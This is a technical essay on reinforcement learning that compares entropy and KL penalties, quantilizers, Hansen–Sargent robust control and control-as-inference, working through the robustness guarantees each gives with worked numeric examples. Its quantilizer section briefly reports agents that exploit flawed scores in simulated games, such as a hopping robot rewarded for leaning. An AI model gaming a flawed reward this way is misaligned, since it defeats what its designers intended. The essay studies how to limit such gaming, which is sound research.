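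Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set for two actions. When τ is large, the boundary is almost a straight line, because a small raise to one action's reward allows a cut of about the same size to the other's, adjusted for how often π0 takes each action. As τ shrinks, the boundary bends into a right angle, and hardly any cuts remain possible. At the worst point for the agent, the boundary's slope gives the ratio of the agent's action probabilities. In the running example, the agent plays Risky with probability 0.69 and Safe with probability 0.31, a ratio of 2.2. Cutting Risky slightly more at that point would require a raise to Safe 2.2 times as large as the extra cut. Since the agent plays Risky 2.2 times as often as Safe, the two changes would cancel out and the adversary would gain nothing.

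The same penalty can correspond to more than one robust set. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Derman and colleagues associate the same KL penalty with a smaller set that has a different shape but the same worst case. The KL set consists of the perturbations for which every policy meets its guarantee. A single policy also meets its guarantee for many rewards outside this set, because its own average loss only has to stay below its own penalty. The KL set also depends on measuring the penalty from π0. An entropy bonus gives a different set, even when it leads to the same policy.

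### Many steps and other penalties

In a task with many steps, the adversary can change the reward of each action in each state. The limit applies to each state separately, so an increase in one state can't offset a cut in another. The worst perturbation under the optimal policy is the action's *advantage*, a reinforcement learning term for the value of taking the action now and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of the state.

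Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a grid world where an agent gets 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. With a strong penalty, the agent withstands larger cuts but has a lower penalized score. They check that the altered rewards leave the agent indifferent between actions in every state, as they should if the policy is optimal.

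*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* also allows more general penalties on the policy, and the choice determines the adversary's penalty for changing the reward. If the policy's penalty is the sum of the squared visitation frequencies, the adversary's is a quarter of the sum of the squared perturbations, just as the earlier curve x² gave s²/4. If an agent has no reward and learns only by imitating an expert, with a KL penalty for straying from the expert's visits, the adversary invents a reward. It tries to make the best achievable return low, but its penalty grows exponentially as it lowers rewards where the expert goes.

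The paper also proves that the regularized policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case reward, and calls this striking. With a KL penalty, however, every policy is optimal for a worst-case reward of the form the paper derives, because the proof shows that they all have the same return. In the two-action example, both actions have a worst-case reward of 1.478. The soft policy differs from the others in its guarantee across the whole robust set. The adversary in these sequential versions also does not change the transition probabilities.

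*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* tests the idea on two simulated control tasks. In one, an agent swings up a pendulum and holds it upright. During training, the experimenters add about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which makes bad positions look better than they are. They then score the agent on the true reward. Agents trained with some entropy bonus do better than those trained with none, but a bonus weight of 1 hurts performance. A similar test with HalfCheetah, a running robot, gives the same pattern, though there a weight of 2.5 hurts performance.

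These results are encouraging, but they don't test the KL guarantee. The true rewards are never meaningfully higher than the training rewards and are often much lower, so the errors lie outside the robust set. An entropy bonus also makes an agent explore more while it learns, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Where doubt about rewards comes from

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give three ordinary reasons to doubt a reward: the designer may be unsure what to reward, the users may want different things at different times, or the agent may be unable to observe something that matters. For example, a doctor who can't see which illness a patient has doesn't know which treatment will succeed. Like Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine derive a game against an adversary who chooses the reward, and they distinguish it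 from the usual robust control problem, where the dynamics change.

They also give a reason to randomize that involves no adversary. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and the right jar with probability 0.2, and an agent keeps looking until it finds the cookie, using the same policy each time. An agent that always looks left may never find it. The best policy looks in each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it looks left two times in three. It needs 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 attempts on average, against 2 for a coin toss. A soft optimizer with τ = 1 and the coin toss as its reference would follow the same policy if each jar's reward were half the log of its probability.

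The result depends on the agent's inability to learn from failed attempts. An agent that remembered looking left would look right next and need only 1.2 attempts on average. So the argument applies better to a policy that has to be fixed in advance than to an agent that can adapt.

### Quantilizers

A KL penalty restrains the average log ratio between π and π0, while a *quantilizer* puts a hard cap on the ratio itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for agents whose utility function leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

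A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. With the coin as the reference policy and q = 0.8, Risky ranks first and fills 0.5 of the top 0.8, and Safe fills the other 0.3. The quantilizer therefore plays Risky with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and Safe with probability 0.375. With q = 1 it matches the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it chooses the best action that the reference policy ever takes.

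No action can be more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under π0. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

Σ π(a) c(a) = Σ π0(a) [π(a)/π0(a)] c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) c(a)

So a 0.1-quantilizer incurs at most 10 times the reference policy's average hidden cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The cost of 1.2 omitted from the score averages 0.6 under the coin and 0.625 × 1.2 = 0.75 under the 0.8-quantilizer, which equals the upper bound of 0.6/0.8.

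The adversary here chooses the hidden costs, subject to their average under π0 being at most some k. It does the most harm by putting all the cost on an action with the highest ratio π/π0. The agent's worst case is then its expected reward minus k times its largest ratio, and that penalty replaces the KL penalty. For a given largest ratio, the agent gets the most reward by giving the best actions as much probability as that ratio allows, as a quantilizer does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee against such costs than a quantilizer whose q suits k.

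The uncertainty is still about payoffs. The hidden cost belongs to the action, and the quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, so replacing Risky with a guaranteed payoff of 1.8 again changes nothing. Unlike the KL set, the quantilizer's robust set includes pure cuts, but it requires a known bound on the hidden cost of the reference policy.

Quantilizers and soft optimizers can behave very differently when one rare action has an enormous score. Suppose the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over a million actions. All of them score 0 except one, which exploits a flaw in the score and gets 20 when its true value is −100. The score overstates that action's value by 120, so the average overstatement under the reference policy is 0.00012. A 0.1-quantilizer makes an action at most 10 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, whatever its score. It therefore picks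 the exploit once in 100,000 times, for an average overstatement of 0.0012. A soft optimizer with τ = 1 picks it 99.8% of the time, for an average overstatement of about 120. At τ = 2 the soft optimizer picks it only about 2% of the time, so its safety depends on setting τ high enough for scores that nobody may have anticipated.

In the two-action example the difference is small. The soft policy plays Risky 0.69/0.5 = 1.38 times as often as the coin does, so the average of any non-negative hidden cost is at most 1.38 times what it is under the coin. Any soft policy has such a ratio, but the ratio depends on the scores, and a large enough error in them can raise it to as much as 1/π0(a).

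Quantilizers lose their guarantee when the hidden part of the reward has no upper limit. Suppose Safe has a hidden benefit of M and Risky a hidden harm of M. These cancel under the coin, so its average reward equals its average score. The 0.8-quantilizer loses 0.625M − 0.375M = 0.25M, and the adversary can make M as large as it likes. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can't exceed c, a term of c(1 − q)/q covers the extra loss, which here is 0.25c. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization rather than a quantilizer between them.

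Carey also tried quantilizers on three games with flawed scores, training them on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. One game rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward when the designer wanted it to move forward. In all three, an agent that maximized the flawed score exploited it and did badly on the true one, while the quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. Carey points out that the trained agents only approximate the distributions in the theorems, which may hurt performance more than quantilizing helps.

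MIRI reports that Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when the ordinary actions in the reference distribution tend to have extreme expected utilities, and in repeated games. The cap helps explain the problem with repeated games. An agent that makes ten choices with q = 0.5 can be up to 1,024 (2^10) times as likely as the reference policy to produce a particular sequence of actions. If a hidden cost arises only from the whole sequence, the bound on that cost grows by the same factor.

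## How to tell which uncertainty an objective covers

Authors often call an objective robust without specifying the adversary, and a KL term alone doesn't identify one. The answer depends on what the distribution inside the penalty describes and on who gets to choose it. For an unfamiliar objective, these steps usually settle the matter:

1. Find the distribution that the penalty restrains, which is the one before the bars in KL(·‖·), and work out what it is a distribution over. It might cover actions, next states, candidate models or whole histories.
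2. Ask who controls that distribution in reality. An agent controls its own actions, but usually not what follows them.
3. Check whether the objective takes a maximum or a minimum over the distribution. If someone has already solved that optimization, what remains is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. A positive multiple of utility in the exponent then indicates a maximum, and a negative multiple a minimum.
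4. Name the dual variable, meaning whatever the imagined adversary changes. If the agent maximizes over its own policy, the adversary changes the rewards. If nature minimizes over the world model, the adversary changes the probabilities. If the objective maximizes over a world model that the agent can't control, no adversary is attacking the model.
5. State the robust set in words, including the reference distribution and the changes that the adversary can't make.

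Here is an objective where the sign is easy to miss. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, value an action at

(1/β) log Σ μ(m) e^(βR(m))

where μ(m) is the agent's belief in a candidate model m and R(m) is the action's mean payoff under that model. The restrained distribution is a belief over models, and the agent has no say in which model is true. Everything else depends on the sign of β. A positive β shifts belief towards models in which the action does well, which Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest as a way to encourage exploration. A negative β shifts it towards models in which the action does badly.

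With equal weight on the three earlier models of Risky, whose chances of losing are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, Risky is worth 1.92 at β = 1 and 1.68 at β = −1, compared with a mean of 1.8. Only the negative β protects the agent, and its robust set contains only reweightings of the three models, so the adversary can't raise the chance of losing above 0.3. At the same weight, an adversary that changes the odds of winning and losing directly lowered Risky's value much further, to −1.40.

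### The two dualities side by side

| | Penalty on the policy (soft optimization) | Penalty on beliefs (Hansen and Sargent) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained distribution | Policy π, held near π0 | World model p, held near q |
| Who chooses it | The agent, to raise the score | Nature, to lower the score |
| Solved form | τ log Σ π0 e^(r/τ), a soft maximum over actions | −θ log Σ q e^(−u/θ), a soft minimum over outcomes |
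| What the adversary changes | Rewards, with the odds fixed | Odds, with the payoffs fixed |
| Robust set | Rewards whose cuts and raises satisfy Σ π0 e^(Δ/τ) ≤ 1 | Models near q, with a guarantee that drops by θ per unit of divergence |
| Weight near zero | Highest-scoring action, worth 1.8 | Worst outcome q allows, −3 for Risky |
| Very large weight | Reference policy, worth 1.4 | Expected utility under q, 1.8 for Risky |

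The policy penalty is the one that gives a guarantee about rewards, even though its soft maximum sounds optimistic. A maximum is optimistic only when it is over something the agent doesn't control. The agent chooses its actions, so taking a soft maximum over them is planning.

The weights θ and τ work in opposite directions because they penalize different players. θ penalizes nature for each unit of divergence, so a larger θ restrains nature and describes an agent that trusts its model more. τ penalizes the agent, and a larger τ means a larger robust set, because the reward adversary can still make every change it could make at a smaller τ. The most that the adversary can cut from Risky's reward is τ log 2, which is 0.69 at τ = 1 and 2.77 at τ = 4.

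This protection lowers the agent's guaranteed score. The best soft policy scores 1.64 at τ = 0.25, 1.48 at τ = 1 and 1.42 at τ = 4. Raising θ, by contrast, raises Risky's value. A large τ is a sign of less confidence, the opposite of what a reader of Hansen and Sargent might expect.

The objectives also differ in their limits, though both become a plain average when the weight is very large. A very large θ gives an average over outcomes, which leaves the agent with no protection against a wrong model. With a very large τ, the average is over the reference policy's actions, so the agent is protected from a misleading score only to the extent that the reference policy is good. If π0 played Risky 99% of the time, a soft optimizer with a huge τ would too. A Hansen–Sargent agent with a tiny θ would play Safe, because it compares the actions' worst outcomes and has no reference policy.

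Leaving out the reference policy can make τ appear to have the reverse effect. Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper analysed an entropy bonus and limited the adversary to Σ e^(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1, which omits π0. In the running example, this sum is 2 when the adversary changes nothing, so the original reward lies outside the robust set. With the bonus, the best policy at τ = 1 scores 2.17, which is more than the reward for either action. A guarantee of 2.17 can therefore hold only for rewards that have been raised, and a larger τ inflates the score further. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute the surprising suggestion that stronger regularization may reduce robustness to this omission. When they measure the penalty from a uniform reference policy, more regularization gives more robustness, though the agent acts identically in both cases.

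### Control as inference

The belief penalty can also appear with its sign reversed, in a well-known approach that treats planning as probabilistic inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, introduces a fictional yes-or-no signal that a step was "optimal" and sets its probability to e^reward. Planning then means assuming that the signal appeared and inferring which action the agent probably took, instead of searching for the best action.

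Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the example keeps the signal's probabilities from exceeding 1 and changes no comparison. The signal then appears with probability e^−2 = 0.135 after Safe, 1 after a win on Risky and 0.0025 after a loss. Averaged over wins and losses, it appears 80% of the time after Risky. If a coin chose the action and the signal appeared, the probability that the action was Risky is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.135) = 0.86. The soft optimizer with τ = 1 and the same coin as its reference played Risky 69% of the time.

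The gap arises because the signal is evidence about both the action and the luck that followed it. Given the signal, the chance that Risky lost falls from 20% to 0.06%. This is a sound inference about the past, since most of the histories that went well contain a win. But it is a bad basis for a plan, because choosing Risky tomorrow still carries a 20% chance of losing.

The same calculation is a KL problem over whole histories, or *trajectories*. For one action a and one outcome x, the divergence splits into two parts:

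KL(trajectories) = KL(π‖π0) + Σ π(a) KL(p(x|a)‖q(x|a))

The left-hand side compares an imagined distribution of trajectories with the one that π0 and q would produce. The KL(π‖π0) term is the ordinary policy penalty. The other term is Hansen and Sargent's belief penalty, with one change: the agent picks p, and picks it to raise its own score. At weight 1, Risky is then worth

log(0.8e^3 + 0.2e^−3) = log(16.07 + 0.01) = 2.78

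against a true mean of 1.8. Hansen and Sargent's nature, at the same weight, multiplies the odds of losing by 403. This agent divides them by 403.

Levine describes the problem similarly. The agent plans as if it had some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones, so it leaves unlikely disasters out of its risky plans. This does little harm in the running example, because Risky is the better action anyway. If Risky won only 40% of the time, its mean would be −0.6, but the agent would still value it at 2.09 and play it 75% of the time. A soft optimizer that kept the true odds would play it 17% of the time.

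Levine's remedy is to freeze the dynamics, so that the agent can change only its policy. The belief term is then zero, Risky is worth 1.8 again and its probability returns to 0.69. In a task with many steps, the difference lies in how the planner values an action:

- with the dynamics free, reward + log E[e^(V(next state))]
- with the dynamics frozen, reward + E[V(next state)]

Here V is the value of a state and E averages over next states under the true dynamics. A reader can check a paper's objective for a logarithm outside an average over next states. If the exponent inside is V, the agent is optimistic about the world. If it is −V/θ, with −θ in front of the logarithm, the agent is pessimistic in Hansen and Sargent's way. If there is no such logarithm, the agent treats its world model as correct, even if it chooses its actions softly.

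The problem doesn't appear in deterministic tasks, because each action has only one possible outcome and the agent can't assume a lucky one. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) notes that the popular inference approach is equivalent to maximum entropy reinforcement learning when the dynamics are deterministic. Testing an implementation only on deterministic tasks would show no difference between the two rules.

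Other work runs into the same issue. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, report that applying Bayesian inference directly to control produces "risk sensitive" controllers, a term that doesn't specify whether they seek risk or avoid it. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022), which studies learning from a fixed batch of data, also forces the inferred dynamics to match the real ones, on the grounds that the inferred policy wouldn't otherwise be meaningful in the actual environment.

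### When the agent really does choose the next state

A maximum over next states isn't always a mistake. In an ordinary control problem, the controller picks an action, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next states. Todorov (2014) lets the controller pick those probabilities directly. Each state has *passive dynamics*, which apply if the controller does nothing. The controller can impose other dynamics, and its cost is then the KL divergence between the imposed and passive dynamics plus a cost for being in the state.

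Write v(x) for the lowest expected total cost from state x, c(x) for the state's own cost and p0 for the passive dynamics. Solving for the controller's best choice, exactly as for a soft policy, gives

v(x) = c(x) − log Σ p0(x'|x) e^(−v(x'))

With z = e^(−v), this becomes z(x) = e^(−c(x)) Σ p0(x'|x) z(x'). This equation is linear in z, so researchers call such problems *linearly solvable*. Since v is a cost, −v is a utility, so the formula is a soft maximum and the minus sign in the exponent does not indicate pessimism.

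This closely resembles Hansen and Sargent's setup, because the KL term compares two distributions over states of the world. To classify it, we need to know whether the controller can actually change the distribution as the equation assumes. Suppose the agent can steer the gamble behind Risky, with a penalty of 1 per unit of divergence from the passive 80/20 odds. It cuts the chance of losing to 0.06%, incurs a penalty of 0.22 and receives an average reward of 3.00, for a net value of 2.78. The inference agent arrived at the same number, but here it is correct. An agent that plans with the same equation but can't steer the gamble gets only 1.8.

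If the controller really can choose the next-state distribution, that distribution is the policy and the passive dynamics are the reference policy. The dual adversary then changes the cost of reaching each state, so the guarantee again covers changes in payoffs. It doesn't cover errors in the passive dynamics or a motor that fails to produce the transition probabilities the controller chose. The controller also can't reach any state that the passive dynamics give zero probability, just as a soft optimizer can't take an action that π0 gives zero probability.

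You also can't tell from the name "linearly solvable" whether a problem includes an opponent. *Linearly Solvable Markov Games*, by Dvijotham and Todorov, extends the method to certain two-player games, where you have to check separately what each player controls.

### Penalties on how often the agent visits each state

*Relative entropy policy search* (REPS), a reinforcement learning method, restrains the visitation distribution. The environment helps determine which states the agent visits, but this penalty doesn't cover errors in the world model, because the agent can't freely choose its visitation distribution.

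Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, write the restriction as

Σ_b μ(y,b) = Σ_(x,a) P(y|x,a) μ(x,a)

where μ(x,a) is how often the agent is in state x and takes action a, and P is the world's transition probabilities. On the left is how often the agent is in state y. On the right is how often its actions lead there. The agent can visit a good state more often only by acting in ways that lead to it under P. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the standard result that the permitted distributions form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Dividing μ(x,a) by the total for state x recovers the policy.

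So the agent chooses the restrained distribution, takes a maximum over it and leaves the world model fixed. The adversary changes rewards. It does have more freedom than under a policy penalty, though, which limits the changes in each state separately. With a KL penalty on the visitation distribution, Brekelmans and colleagues derive a penalty on the adversary that sums over all states and actions together. The corresponding limit is

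Σ μ0(x,a) e^(Δ(x,a)/τ) ≤ 1

where μ0 is the reference visitation distribution. Suppose the agent faces the Safe-or-Risky choice in two rooms, and the reference policy spends half its time in each and flips a coin in both. With τ = 1, the adversary can cut both rewards in one room by 0.5 if it raises both rewards in the other by 1.05. A policy penalty would rule this out.

The visitation penalty gives better protection than the policy penalty when the score might overrate a whole region of states, and not just particular actions. The divergence between visitation distributions equals the average policy divergence plus the divergence between the state frequencies, so the visitation penalty is at least as large as the policy penalty, and the guaranteed score is no higher.

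Neu and colleagues show that REPS is a form of mirror descent, which repeats a penalized optimization and uses each result as the reference for the next round. The penalty then limits the size of each step, but not how far the agent eventually moves. In the two-action example with τ = 1, each round multiplies the odds of Risky by e^0.8, so the agent plays Risky 69% of the time after one round, 98% after five and 99.97% after ten. Neu and colleagues also prove that an exact version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a popular method with a similar step-limiting penalty, converges to the ordinary optimal policy. The penalties used to reach that policy do not make it robust. It is therefore safe to credit an objective with a robust set only if its reference stays fixed.

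### Lower tails and upper tails

The same mirror image appears when a hard cap on probability ratios replaces the KL penalty. Let nature choose any world model p that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as q does, with α between 0 and 1. Nature does the most damage by putting as much probability as it can on the worst outcomes. The resulting value,

min E_p[u] over all p with p(x) ≤ q(x)/α

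is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In finance this is called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

A quantilizer solves the opposite problem. It puts the same cap on the agent's own policy, relative to π0, and achieves the average over the best fraction α of the reference policy's actions. For Risky and the coin, the two averages are:

| α | Worst fraction α of Risky's outcomes (CVaR) | Best fraction α of the coin's actions (quantilizer) |
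|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | −3 | 1.8 |

Reducing α makes a CVaR agent more cautious, and it switches to Safe once α drops below 0.6, whereas reducing α makes a quantilizer bolder. As with θ and τ, the effect reverses because the cap restrains nature in the CVaR problem and the agent in the quantilizer problem. CVaR covers every world model within the cap, but no hidden costs. The quantilizer covers hidden costs with a known average under π0, but it assumes that the probabilities used to score each action are correct.

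The optimism in a quantilizer's upper tail is harmless if the quantilizer ranks actions, but ranking whole trajectories by how well they turned out brings back the problem with inference. Suppose again that Risky wins only 40% of the time, with α = 0.5. A quantilizer that ranks actions by expected reward always plays Safe and earns 1. One that ranks trajectories keeps all the Risky wins, which are a fifth of the trajectories the coin produces, and fills the rest of its half with Safe, so it learns to play Risky 40% of the time. The trajectories it keeps average 1.8, but the policy it learns from them earns only 0.36 on average. An agent that imitates the highest-scoring human demonstrations, as in Carey's experiments, could make the same mistake if luck affected the scores.

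## Does protection against wrong rewards cover a wrong world model?

In a single decision, a soft optimizer uses its world model only to calculate each action's average payoff. If the model has the wrong odds, the agent gets the wrong averages, just as it would from a wrong reward. We can therefore test whether the guarantee for altered rewards also covers a model error by converting the error into a reward perturbation Δ and checking whether Δ lies in the robust set. Some model errors are covered, but an error that only makes the world worse than the agent expected never is.

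### From wrong odds to wrong rewards

Suppose the agent's model is q and the true probabilities are p. The agent then overestimates the average payoff of action a by

Δ(a) = Σ [q(x|a) − p(x|a)] u(x)

where the sum runs over outcomes x and u(x) is the payoff. If Risky really loses half the time, its mean is 0 and not 1.8, so its Δ is 1.8. Safe pays 1 regardless, so its Δ is 0. If the odds are really 60/40, Risky's Δ is 1.2, the same as when the score leaves out a cost of 1.2. The two errors do the same damage to a soft policy.

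Δ depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. Risky's payoffs are 6 apart, so each percentage point of error in its odds changes its expected payoff by 0.06. For the gamble that pays 9 or −63, the change is 0.72. The soft optimizer does not account for this difference.

In a task with many steps, wrong transition probabilities distort the value the agent expects after each action:

Δ(s,a) = γ Σ [q(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a)] V(s')

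Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and V(s') is what the agent's policy earns from the next state s' onwards in the true world. Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0. The agent thinks the chance of reaching the first is 0.9, but it is really 0.6. With γ = 0.9, Δ is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.6) × 10 = 2.7. The conversion is exact, so the policy earns the same in the true world with the original rewards as in the modelled world with rewards r − Δ.

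However, V depends on the policy, so Δ does too. A state may be worth 10 only to an agent that acts well once it gets there. So no single altered reward function can replace an altered world for every policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to planning for the worst case over many steps, attributes the difference to the fact that a policy's return is linear in the rewards but generally not in the transition probabilities. For example, an agent that has to get through two doors to win a prize of 1, with a 0.8 chance at each, has an expected return of 0.64. Lowering both chances by 0.1 reduces this by 0.15, and lowering them by 0.2 reduces it by 0.28, which is less than twice as much. Cutting the prize always reduces the expected return by 0.64 times the cut.

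### Checking the error against the robust set

A perturbation Δ belongs to the KL robust set if Σ π0(a) e^(Δ(a)/τ) is at most 1. Suppose π0 gives two actions equal probability, τ = 1, and Δ is 1.8 for one action and 0 for the other. The sum is then 0.5 × e^1.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.52, which exceeds 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Jensen's inequality explains why the set excludes errors that overstate the reference policy's average. It states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average:

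Σ π0(a) e^(Δ(a)/τ) ≥ e^(Σ π0(a) Δ(a)/τ)

If the left side is at most 1, the average of Δ under π0 can't be positive. A model error therefore fits in the set only if the reference policy does at least as well in the true world as in the model. In the running example, Safe's Δ is always 0, so any worsening of Risky's odds, however slight, pushes the sum above 1 at every τ, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

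The weaker bound for errors outside the set still applies, with the guaranteed score lowered by τ times the log of the sum. At τ = 1 it gives:

| True chance that Risky loses | Sum (limit is 1) | Weaker bound | Soft policy earns | Coin earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| 0.30 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
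| 0.50 | 3.52 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

With 50/50 odds, the bound still guarantees 0.22, and the policy earns 0.31. Ashlag and colleagues build this drop into their version of the reward guarantee by giving the adversary an extra budget ε, which lowers the guaranteed score by ε. A budget of 1.26 would allow the 50/50 odds, but the designer would have to know to set it that high.

The soft policy beats an ordinary maximizer here, which always plays Risky and earns 0, but only because Risky looked better under the model. If the model had put Risky's chance of winning at 0.65, for a mean of 0.9, the maximizer would play Safe and earn 1. The soft optimizer would play Risky 48% of the time and, with true odds of 50/50, earn 0.52. A Hansen–Sargent agent with θ = 4 plays Safe and earns 1 even with the original model.

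Model errors can pass the test when they hurt one action and help another. Suppose we replace Safe with a bet against Risky that pays 10 if Risky would lose and costs 1.25 if Risky would win. The bet's mean is also 1, so the soft policy is unchanged. If the true chance of losing is 0.25, Risky's Δ is 0.3 and the opposing bet's is −0.56. The sum is 0.96, and the guarantee holds. At a chance of 0.3 the sum is 1.07, so the error falls outside the set even though the coin's average has gone up. Doubling τ brings the error back inside the set. Here a stronger penalty does protect against a wrong model, but this depends on having actions that do well in different circumstances.

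### Why a policy penalty can't measure model errors

Ashlag and colleagues showed that entropy bonuses can't match worst-case problems over transitions, and the same holds for any penalty that depends only on the policy and the assumed transition probabilities. To prove this, suppose every action in every state earns the same reward. Then no change to the transitions can affect the agent's return, so the penalty must be zero for every policy. Since the penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, it must also be zero when the rewards differ.

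KL(π‖π0) is a penalty of this kind. It stays the same if we replace Risky with a sure payment, even though wrong odds could then do no harm. The theorem rules out an exact match, but a guarantee could still happen to hold for some altered worlds.

They also show that an entropy bonus can do unlimited harm to a risk-averse agent. In their construction, one action has a certain return and another has almost the same mean return but a chance of disaster. The ordinary maximizer takes the certain return. With the entropy bonus, the agent chooses the other action about half the time, because the difference in means is too small to outweigh the bonus. For any bonus weight, a severe enough disaster makes the soft policy's CVaR worse than the maximizer's by any chosen amount.

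### Eysenbach and Levine's two theorems

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove separate results for altered rewards and altered dynamics. For rewards, they prove that if a policy gives every action some probability, its expected reward plus entropy equals its worst expected reward over a set of altered reward functions. The adversary that chooses the altered rewards is limited on average over the states the policy visits, so it can make large changes in some states if it makes small ones elsewhere.

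They also suggest how to protect an agent against a chosen list of rewards by searching for a training reward whose robust set contains the whole list. On ten problems with five actions and five possible rewards each, this method achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward on average, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly at random.

The dynamics theorem needs a different training reward. Write p for the training dynamics, p̃ for the altered ones and T for the number of steps, and suppose all rewards are positive. The proof starts by taking the logarithm of the return in the altered world and applying Jensen's inequality:

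log(return under p̃) ≥ log T + E_p[ Σ (1/T) log r ] − E_p[ Σ log(p/p̃) ]

The sums run over steps. Everything on the right is an average over the training world, and log(p/p̃) enters just as a reward perturbation would. Eysenbach and Levine then apply the same duality as before. This time the adversary's perturbation depends on the next state as well as the action, so the duality produces the entropy of both. The policy's entropy is the usual bonus, and the entropy of the next state becomes part of the reward:

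r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state)

This is their "pessimistic" reward, r̄. By the theorem, in every altered world within a budget ε, a policy's return plus its entropy bonus is at least T times the exponential of its entropy-regularized score on r̄. They calculate that ε is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, and conclude that a stronger entropy bonus protects against larger changes.

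The bound is too high as printed. For example, an agent with only one available action takes one step, earns 1 and ends in one of two states, each with probability one half. The next-state entropy is log 2, so the printed bound is 2, but the agent earns 1 in every possible world. The formula omits the adversary's budget, which is log 2 here even if the adversary changes nothing. Subtracting it inside the exponential gives the correct value of 1. Ashlag and colleagues point out that earlier reward guarantees left out the budget or the bonus weight. They subtract the budget in their own bound for changed dynamics, which uses an entropy bonus on the states visited.

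With this correction, the theorem's guarantee is never stronger than the inequality at the start of the proof, and that inequality holds for every policy, random or not. Much of the protection must therefore come from the logarithm, which makes low rewards count for more.

We can see this with Safe and Risky after adding 4 to every payoff to make them positive. Safe then pays 5, with a logarithm of 1.61. Risky pays 7 or 1, and its average logarithm is 1.56, so the logarithm alone ranks Safe first. The next-state entropy adds 0.50 to Risky and nothing to Safe, which puts Risky back in front. Eysenbach and Levine include this term because random transitions are harder for the adversary to exploit. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the three training rewards lead to these policies:

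| Training reward | Chance of playing Risky | Earnings if the odds are really 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoff | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Logarithm only | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Logarithm and next-state entropy | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Eysenbach and Levine warn that their robust set differs from the KL sets other researchers use, and that maximum entropy training may not protect against those. Their divergence is built from the ratio p/p̃, so it is infinite if the altered world rules out a transition that was possible in training. Hansen and Sargent's nature, by contrast, can make Risky lose every time with a divergence of only log 5, about 1.61. But nature can never introduce an outcome that q rules out, whereas Eysenbach and Levine's adversary can. In their example of a system with normally distributed noise, the adversary can shift the next state only if it also makes the noise larger.

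Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) make a related criticism in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. They describe the link between entropy and altered transitions as a weak duality that applies only to specific sets. They also question how a policy would perform if the rewards and transitions were wrong at the same time, since the analysis treats them separately.

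### Experiments with changed worlds

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than their theorem. In the simplest experiment, they trained simulated robots and then changed the robots' masses. Agents with a large entropy bonus did about as well as or better than agents from two robustness methods that train against an adversary. The agents with the entropy bonus used a newer learning algorithm, so Eysenbach and Levine also tried giving the adversarial methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, though one adversarial method with larger networks did best on a hopping robot with large masses.

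The two agents in the puck-pushing comparison ran the same code and differed only in the bonus weight, which was 0.01 for one and 0.00001 for the other. Another test moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. All the agents did well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest bonus coped with large displacements.

In a peg-insertion task, a search algorithm looked for the shift in the hole's position that hurt each trained policy most. Both the ordinary and the maximum entropy agent succeeded almost every time when the shifts were small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum entropy agent still succeeded, and at larger shifts both failed. The ordinary agent always took the same route to the hole, while the maximum entropy agent took many routes.

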